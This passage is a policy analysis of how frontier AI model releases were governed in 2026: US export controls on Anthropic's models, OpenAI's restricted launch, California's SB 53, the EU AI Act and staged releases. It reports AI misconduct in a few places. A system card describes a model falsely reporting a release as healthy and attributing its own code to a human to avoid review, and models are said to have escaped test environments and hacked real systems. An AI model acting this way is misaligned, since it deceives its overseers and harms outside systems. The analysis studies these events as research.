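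Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the letter rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said that no other department had reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't have to consult them before telling a company that it needs a licence.

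The models came back in stages:

- **26 June:** A second letter let selected American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. Anthropic says these promises partly continue existing work. Since it announced them on the day the controls ended, the government may also have lifted the controls partly in return for them.

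Lasswell treated making a rule, invoking it against someone and applying it as separate functions. Here, one department did all three in a single letter. Anthropic learned of the rule three days after releasing the models, whereas drivers knew they would have to wear seat belts before police could stop them for not doing so, because Parliament had debated the law for years.

### Is access to a model an export?

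Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the department relied on. A 2018 statute lets it set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Congress had therefore authorised export controls in general, but it is disputed whether it authorised this one.

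One difficulty is that Anthropic had not sent the model anywhere. The model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and customers send it requests and receive answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau treated this kind of remote access to software as a service, not an export, as long as the customer received no underlying technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Legislators would have little need for the bill if the bureau already had that power.

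Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best argument for treating access as an export, which is that access may eventually transfer some of the technology through distillation. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, but the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

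The comparison is useful but incomplete. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models, so the department could argue that the danger is real. But distillation threatens every good model on public sale, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out two.

The letter was also much broader than the regulation, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. The letter covered every foreign national, including civilians from countries such as Canada and Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fears about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

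Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. The next day a Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and run. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, so it was probably not a response to the letter. The release still illustrates a limit of export controls, which can remove an American model from the market but not a foreign one that people have already downloaded.

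### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when the administration asked the company in late June to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's talks with officials about the release began before Anthropic switched off its models, so that episode did not prompt them.

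On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

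The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries.

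OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." According to the official, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and all the testing and meetings are voluntary.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have had a legal right to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, as the official implied, but it also had good reason to wait for the government's approval, because two weeks earlier a competitor had lost its two best models overnight.

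### The framework that the public cannot read

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order requires the hacking tests, but not the framework, to be classified. A White House official suggested that the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

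The companies that the framework would affect had therefore read a version of it, but the people their models might endanger had not. Critics had also complained about developers' privileged access when the EU wrote its code of practice, but they could at least read each draft.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its lawyers wanted the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case.

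The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

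- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as the record that covers its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners with clearance for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security". It relied on an exemption for properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework, or the official may have been imprecise. For the messages, the government also gave a more ordinary reason for secrecy, that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer records. That would justify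 withholding the customers' names but not the terms on which companies take part.

The 28 messages are the most informative items on the list, even without their contents. The first is dated the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, and they continue until well after its public release. Officials were therefore still telling companies which customers had clearance after the framework was complete. The list does not show whether officials refused any customer a company asked for.

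Protect Democracy says the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". This is too strong if the process really is voluntary, because officials need a special statute to compel a company to cooperate, but not to ask it to. How much the missing legal basis matters therefore depends on how free the companies are to refuse.

### Is it a licensing system in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the companies are not free to refuse. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now has a say in which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though he accepts that no single step created a licence. He thinks the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer, including those the government has only asked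 for help.

Some people on the right also criticised the policy. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calling federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration denounced licensing and then created the worst version of it, because the decision came after the model's release and followed no agreed threshold.

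The administration defends the order by saying that it disclaims licensing and that companies make the final decision. Testimony from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, weakens that defence because it shows that the arrangement is not fully voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

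Government approval of a frontier model release differs from an ordinary licence. A driver knows what the test involves, can retake it after failing, and commits an offence by driving without a licence, whereas a developer doesn't know in advance which release would be an offence, or whether any would. The government's power over Anthropic was closer to a product recall, since the government used it after the models were on sale. With GPT-5.6, the possibility of another such order probably made an informal request hard to refuse.

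The evidence that companies needed the government's goodwill comes mainly from two cases in June 2026, before the framework existed. The claim is well supported for that month, but there is much less evidence about how the system has worked since August. No developer is known to have openly refused a request, so nobody has tested the threat. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

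Secrecy matters here because the power could be abused. Conner imagines an administration that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, and without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out that the fight influenced the June letter. Conner acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

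The president has a better claim than a company's chief executive to accept risks on the public's behalf, because voters elected him. But voters elect a president only every four years and cannot read the rule, so their consent to it is weak.

#### The accord on "super intelligence"

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports four layers of oversight, with internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The agreement creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force.

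The accord does not give the government a new way to stop a model. It mostly asks companies to check themselves or pay others to check them. A company's board could use a critical audit to delay a release, but it could already do that. The accord is more open than the August framework in one respect, since the companies made their promises in public and reporters can ask whether they have kept them.

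### California enforces rules that companies write

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is an ordinary statute. The legislature passed it in September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

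The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. The company must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it involves outside assessors. If it doesn't follow the framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company's framework promises an outside test of every model whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. If the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it violates SB 53, even though no statute mentions that test. Without SB 53, critics could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

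If the framework says only that the company "may consider" an outside test, the company can skip the test without consequences. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague language in company frameworks before the law took effect, so the law did not create the practice. But it does little to discourage it while the required level of detail is unsettled, which *Trust but Verify* notes is still an open question.

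Several other provisions make evasion harder. A company must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases it, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. It must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. It also may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore weaken a promise without anyone's permission, but it has to do so in public.

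SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce only the framework that a company publishes under the law. Promises that appear only in a separate safety policy, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, may be much harder to enforce.

SB 53 does not require the California government to approve a model, and it gives nobody the power to halt one. A stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop them. SB 53 relies on the risk of a fine instead. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would also be embarrassing, but a company racing a competitor might decide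 that a fine was worth paying.

In terms of the policy cycle, California's legislature legitimated a duty for companies to have a rule and follow it. Formulation stayed with the companies, which decide what the rule says, and elected representatives have never decided how much hacking ability is too much.

### The European Union can act after release

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

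A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this condition. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the model from theft. These duties come from the Act itself, so a vague company framework does not remove them. This is the main difference from California.

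The Act leaves most of the detail to the code of practice. A company that signs the code agrees to do the following before it puts a model on the European market:

- identify the systemic risks and test for them, usually with some independent outside evaluators;
- compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk that the company set in advance;
- go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable;
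- write a report that explains its reasoning, and give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time of the launch.

In some circumstances the full report can arrive up to 15 working days late. Either way, the company doesn't have to wait for the Commission to answer the report or approve the model. European law is stricter about cars, since a manufacturer needs official approval for a new type before selling it.

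Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

For the first year the Commission had few ways to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a routine expense than California's $1 million. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

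In principle, the Commission could do to a model in Europe what the US Commerce Department did to Fable 5, but its authority and procedure would be different. Elected legislators gave the Commission that specific power. The duties a developer must meet are public, the Commission can hold a formal dialogue with the developer before acting, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

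The same procedure may be too slow in an emergency. The Commerce Department's letter took effect immediately, but a careful European investigation could take months, while criminals might already be using the model. The Commission also depends heavily on the developer's report when deciding where to look. If the developer has misunderstood its model, the AI Office may not find out until something goes wrong.

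### Who would approve releases under a new American law?

The events of June led both companies and their critics to ask for clearer federal rules. Although Anthropic had been a target of the government's power, it said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would mainly improve checking, since someone else would still need the authority to stop a model.

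Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that the Commerce Department could make by itself. The department could define the abilities that concern it and publish them as a category of controlled technology, so that every developer would know the threshold. The rule would be clearer and apply more equally, but the legal doubts about treating access as an export would remain.

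| Proposal | Who could stop a release? | Who would check? | Status when proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statutory process | The government, under a new law | Not specified, but on technical grounds | A company's request, June 2026 |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | The evaluators could report but not stop | Outsiders working inside each company | A chief executive's proposal, autumn 2026 |
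| Conner's temporary restriction | The president, for a limited time | Courts, and possibly Congress | A think tank's recommendation, summer 2026 |
| A published export category | The Commerce Department, through licences | The department and its testing body | A law firm's suggestion, June 2026 |

None of these proposals would have Congress vote on individual models. Anthropic and Conner both want something like an emergency brake, with a legislature deciding who may use it and under what conditions. Both leave open how dangerous a model would have to be to justify using it.

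Anthropic has proposed a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could do the same tasks. A government using this scale would probably have asked for a better filter and left Fable 5 on sale.

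A common scale that officials could apply to every company would help them explain their decisions. But companies with models to sell are drafting this one, and it covers only safeguard failures, so it would not help an official decide whether a model with sound safeguards was too dangerous to release. It also cannot determine what score should trigger a withdrawal, because that depends on how much risk the public will accept in return for the model's benefits. Companies can supply the measurements, but under Anthropic's own proposal for a statutory process, Congress would have to decide who sets that score.

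Congress would also have to decide how quickly the government can act. A court hearing before every withdrawal would protect companies from arbitrary orders but might leave a dangerous model on sale for weeks. Conner's temporary power is a reasonable compromise because officials could act first but would then have to defend the decision. For example, a law could make an order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, so under that rule the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence before the models came back.

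## How is an approved release carried out in stages?

Even if a law settled who may stop a release, a developer's staff would still have to carry out the releases that go ahead. They choose the first customers, set the filters and decide when to give more people access. This is the implementation stage of the policy cycle. The terms of a staged release keep changing during this stage, and the company carrying it out usually makes the changes, whereas Britain's seat-belt rule stayed the same while the police enforced it.

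### Internal use comes first

A developer's own employees are nearly always a new model's first users. When Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the company's staff had already spent weeks using the model to look for software flaws, and many partner organisations had also been using it for several weeks. The public announcement therefore came at the second stage of the release or later.

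Internal use can reveal problems that formal tests miss. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the release of Mythos 5 in June reports the model's tests and includes examples of its poor work as a researcher and engineer. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to attribute its own code to a human, which would have avoided a second review.

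Internal use can also harm outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such cases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that developers learned over the summer that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped internal testing environments. Some of the models had hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task.

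Most release rules start to apply only after a developer has begun using the model internally. The American executive order of June 2026 does not limit what employees do with a model before trusted partners get it. The EU's code of practice sets its main deadline at launch. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have rules for some internal uses, but only for models above certain thresholds.

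Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports both ideas on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still immature, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

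### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Mythos line is the best-documented staged release of 2026. The table gives its main steps.

| Date | Who got access | Main safeguards | Evidence or reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Selected partners only, for defensive work | Defenders needed time before other developers had similar models |
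| 2 June: expansion | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet security requirements | Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| 9 June: Fable 5 | The public | Filters passed risky requests to a weaker model | Testers had found no general way round the filters |
| 9 June: Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Same model, with the hacking filters lifted | Partners had already used Mythos Preview for defence |
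| 1 September: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public; vetted users | Similar filters, with fewer false alarms | Anthropic had found no critical way round Fable's filters |
| 9 November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public; approved security and biomedical teams | Filters for Fable, looser ones for Mythos | Fable's safeguards were strong enough for general use |

In April, Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the flaws Mythos Preview had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, but did not say how well they would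 have to work.

The next two steps are hard to reconcile. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that general access would need highly robust safeguards that Anthropic and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

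One possible explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. On 2 June it wanted them to be strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to interfere with legitimate work. A week later it had chosen to release Fable 5 quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When a filter detected hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. Because Anthropic had not published a standard in April, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved that week or the company had relaxed its requirements.

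In testing, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to get round its filters. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

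Amazon researchers then found a narrower technique, which led to the forced withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic's claim was about universal jailbreaks, so the finding did not contradict it, but the smaller gaps that the claim left out turned out to matter to the government.

By September, Anthropic had relaxed one important limit by letting any user of Fable 5.1 ask it to look for flaws in source code, although the filters still blocked many other hacking tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models explains that the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests, but still released the model.

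On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access for which security teams could apply, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. The November models used this system. Biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets Fable with filters that usually send flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

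The evidence for the November release depended heavily on judgement. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its threshold for help with new biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

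He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its research threshold. The testing group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. Those figures are close to the doubling set by Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold applies to overall progress, which can grow more slowly than research output.

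### The OpenAI and Google cases

OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, to a small group of about 20 partners, but it did so because the government asked it to. It had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and planned to release all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public in the following weeks. Axios reported that the request came from two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

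Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and the best route to wider access. The company continued testing during the 13 days before the public release, so the preview may have improved safety. But OpenAI imposed the restriction in response to political pressure, not because the model had failed one of the company's own tests.

The release of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to interpret. In late October, Google was offering the model only to a small group of selected users. It may have done so to check the model's safety, save computing power or build demand.

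### Safety, capacity or publicity?

We can tell these explanations apart by looking at what the developer does when they imply different actions. If a stage is a safety gate, a model that fails a test should stay restricted, even when the company has enough computing power and a competitor has just launched. If computing power is the constraint, the restriction should ease as new machines arrive, and customers who pay more may be able to avoid it. If publicity is the purpose, we should expect the company to advertise the restriction and drop it once people lose interest, even without new safety evidence.

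Computing capacity clearly explains one part of the Fable 5 release. Customers who paid for each use had full access from 9 June. Subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly price, were due to have access included until 22 June and then to pay extra for it until Anthropic had enough computing power. This limit had no obvious safety purpose, because a subscriber with bad intentions could have paid for each use.

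The filters are much better evidence of concern about safety. They depend on what a user asks, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain why Fable 5 answered a question about tax law but passed a question about viruses to another model. They also annoyed paying customers, so publicity is an unlikely motive.

Anthropic's commercial interests may explain some of the filters, though. One blocks attempts to copy Fable's abilities, and another covers work on building frontier models. Anthropic said the second was meant to avoid helping developers who lack comparable safeguards, but it would also slow competitors.

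The April restriction has several possible explanations. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. If those prices reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic may not have been able to serve everyone. The restriction also attracted attention, and the launch partners included some of the world's largest companies. But Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use, and the model found thousands of real flaws, so the defensive purpose had substance.

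Internal records could settle much of this. The most useful would show how much computing power was available on the day of each decision, which test results managers had seen, and which launches they postponed after a bad result. Outsiders mostly see announcements, which companies write after making the decision.

### The implementation gap

Political scientists use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between what a policy promises and what the people carrying it out deliver. In the classic study, *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a federal programme, announced in 1966, to create about 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, mostly through public works. The money was available and hardly anyone opposed the goal, but after three years the programme had created few jobs.

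Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of separate agreements the programme needed, which they put at 70. If each agreement has a 95% chance of success and the chances are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.95^70, or about 3%. Even at 99% each, it is about 49%.

The calculation underestimates most programmes' chances of success. Elinor Bowen pointed out in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that people can try again after a refusal, negotiate several agreements together, or build support so that one agreement makes the next more likely. But the calculation still explains how a policy can fail even when nobody opposes it.

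A much shorter chain of steps can still keep legitimate users from getting help from a restricted model. Suppose a hospital's security team has to apply for access, prove its identity, describe its work, configure its account and get its request past a filter. If each step goes well 95% of the time, about 77 in 100 such teams get the help they need. Configuration is a real step for companies that connect their own software to Fable 5.2, because they have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves.

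An attacker has to get through every layer of protection, so adding layers should reduce the attacker's chance of success. But this works only if the layers fail independently, and a single technique may defeat several. Each new layer also adds another chance that a legitimate user is wrongly refused.

#### Who has discretion?

Michael Lipsky studied the people at the end of such chains in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly and rules that don't fit every case. They cope by developing routines, sorting people into rough categories and favouring cases that look likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these habits become the policy the public experiences. For example, a law may promise every applicant individual attention, but an applicant may get only five minutes at a counter.

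The staff who vet applicants for Mythos are in a similar position. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools. Its staff could examine 50 partners individually, but not hundreds of thousands. Lipsky's work suggests that under this pressure they would approve well-known companies quickly and leave independent researchers waiting. Approval rates and waiting times for different kinds of applicant would show whether this is happening.

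Filters decide far more cases than staff do. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an earlier shift like this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Once computers handled ordinary cases, officials at the counter lost most of their discretion to the people who designed the systems. Similarly, an engineer who makes a filter slightly more sensitive may affect more users in a day than a vetting officer does in a year.

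A small error rate can still affect many people. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If they triggered in 4% of a million sessions, they would interrupt 40,000. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the filters caught all 1,000 of them, the other 39,000 interruptions would affect people doing nothing wrong. The real proportion of malicious sessions may be very different, but a filter for a rare danger will usually interrupt more harmless sessions than malicious ones.

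Users noticed this problem immediately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had deliberately made the range broad because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous biology from useful biology, and it later reduced false alarms substantially. Each adjustment changed who could use the model for what, but none needed a new release decision.

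Anthropic's filter for work on building frontier models shows how much staff can change during implementation. The original *System Card* for Fable 5 stated that this safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, so a researcher could have received worse help without knowing why. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a switch to an Opus model, as its other filters do. This was a significant improvement because users could not have appealed against a restriction they couldn't see, but Anthropic had still approved and launched the hidden version first.

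### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic announced several new limits on 30 November. News reports often merged them, but they apply to different stages of a model's life:

- **Training:** Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress in January.
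- **Internal use:** It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring.
- **AI research:** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the abilities of future ones.
- **Release:** It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

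The release pause is a fairly clear safety gate because Anthropic gave a specific reason for it. According to CyberScoop, Amodei wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had delayed some launches as a result. Outsiders cannot check when the filters reach that standard unless the company publishes it.

The training delay had a different purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

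Anthropic had reasons to want good publicity. It had gone public on 19 November, in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest offering on record. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that day. Its shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

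The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, or thought that greater caution would help the company. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since managers could not be sure how the market would react. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

#### How much time do the measures buy?

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how far these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone them by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

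The difference between six weeks and three days comes mostly from assuming that Anthropic's other research continues. During the delay, its staff can still improve their training methods and run smaller experiments. The large run can then use those improvements to make up much of the lost time. Pausing all research would have a larger effect.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model because they slow the loop in which each AI model helps to build the next. Amodei has proposed that a law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. The table shows the group's median estimates of how long each waiting period would delay two milestones.

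| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies could use small improvements immediately and had to wait only for major new models, the delay would probably be shorter. Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

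The AI Futures Project may have a motive to play down Anthropic's measures, since it favours a much longer slowdown, but it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and supports several of Amodei's proposals. It disagrees with him mainly about how to slow AI down. Amodei prefers to block training or release when a model's safeguards have not kept up with its abilities, while Lifland and his colleagues prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's plan would give officials much more of the discretion that Lipsky described, because they would have to judge whether safeguards were good enough, whereas enforcing a cap would mostly require them to measure computing power.

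The two-to-three-day estimate also measures only one possible benefit of the training delay, its effect on when dangerous capabilities might arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was to have better security and alignment when they do. Six more weeks of work to protect the weights could prevent a theft even if the model's abilities arrived almost on schedule.

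## What is evaluated after release, and does it change the next decision?

The AI Futures Project's figures are forecasts of what Anthropic's measures will achieve. Policy evaluation starts later, once there are results to judge. People can then ask separately whether the model is causing harm, whether its safeguards work, and whether the rule that allowed the release was a good one.

The answers can conflict. In the seat-belt case, a count showed how many people died in crashes, and a roadside survey could show how many drivers wore belts. To decide whether to keep the law, Parliament also needed statisticians to estimate how many people would have died without it. Similarly, a model's filters can work exactly as designed while the model does a kind of harm that nobody designed a filter for. A model can also do no harm under a rule so strict that it kept useful tools from hospitals without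 making anyone safer.

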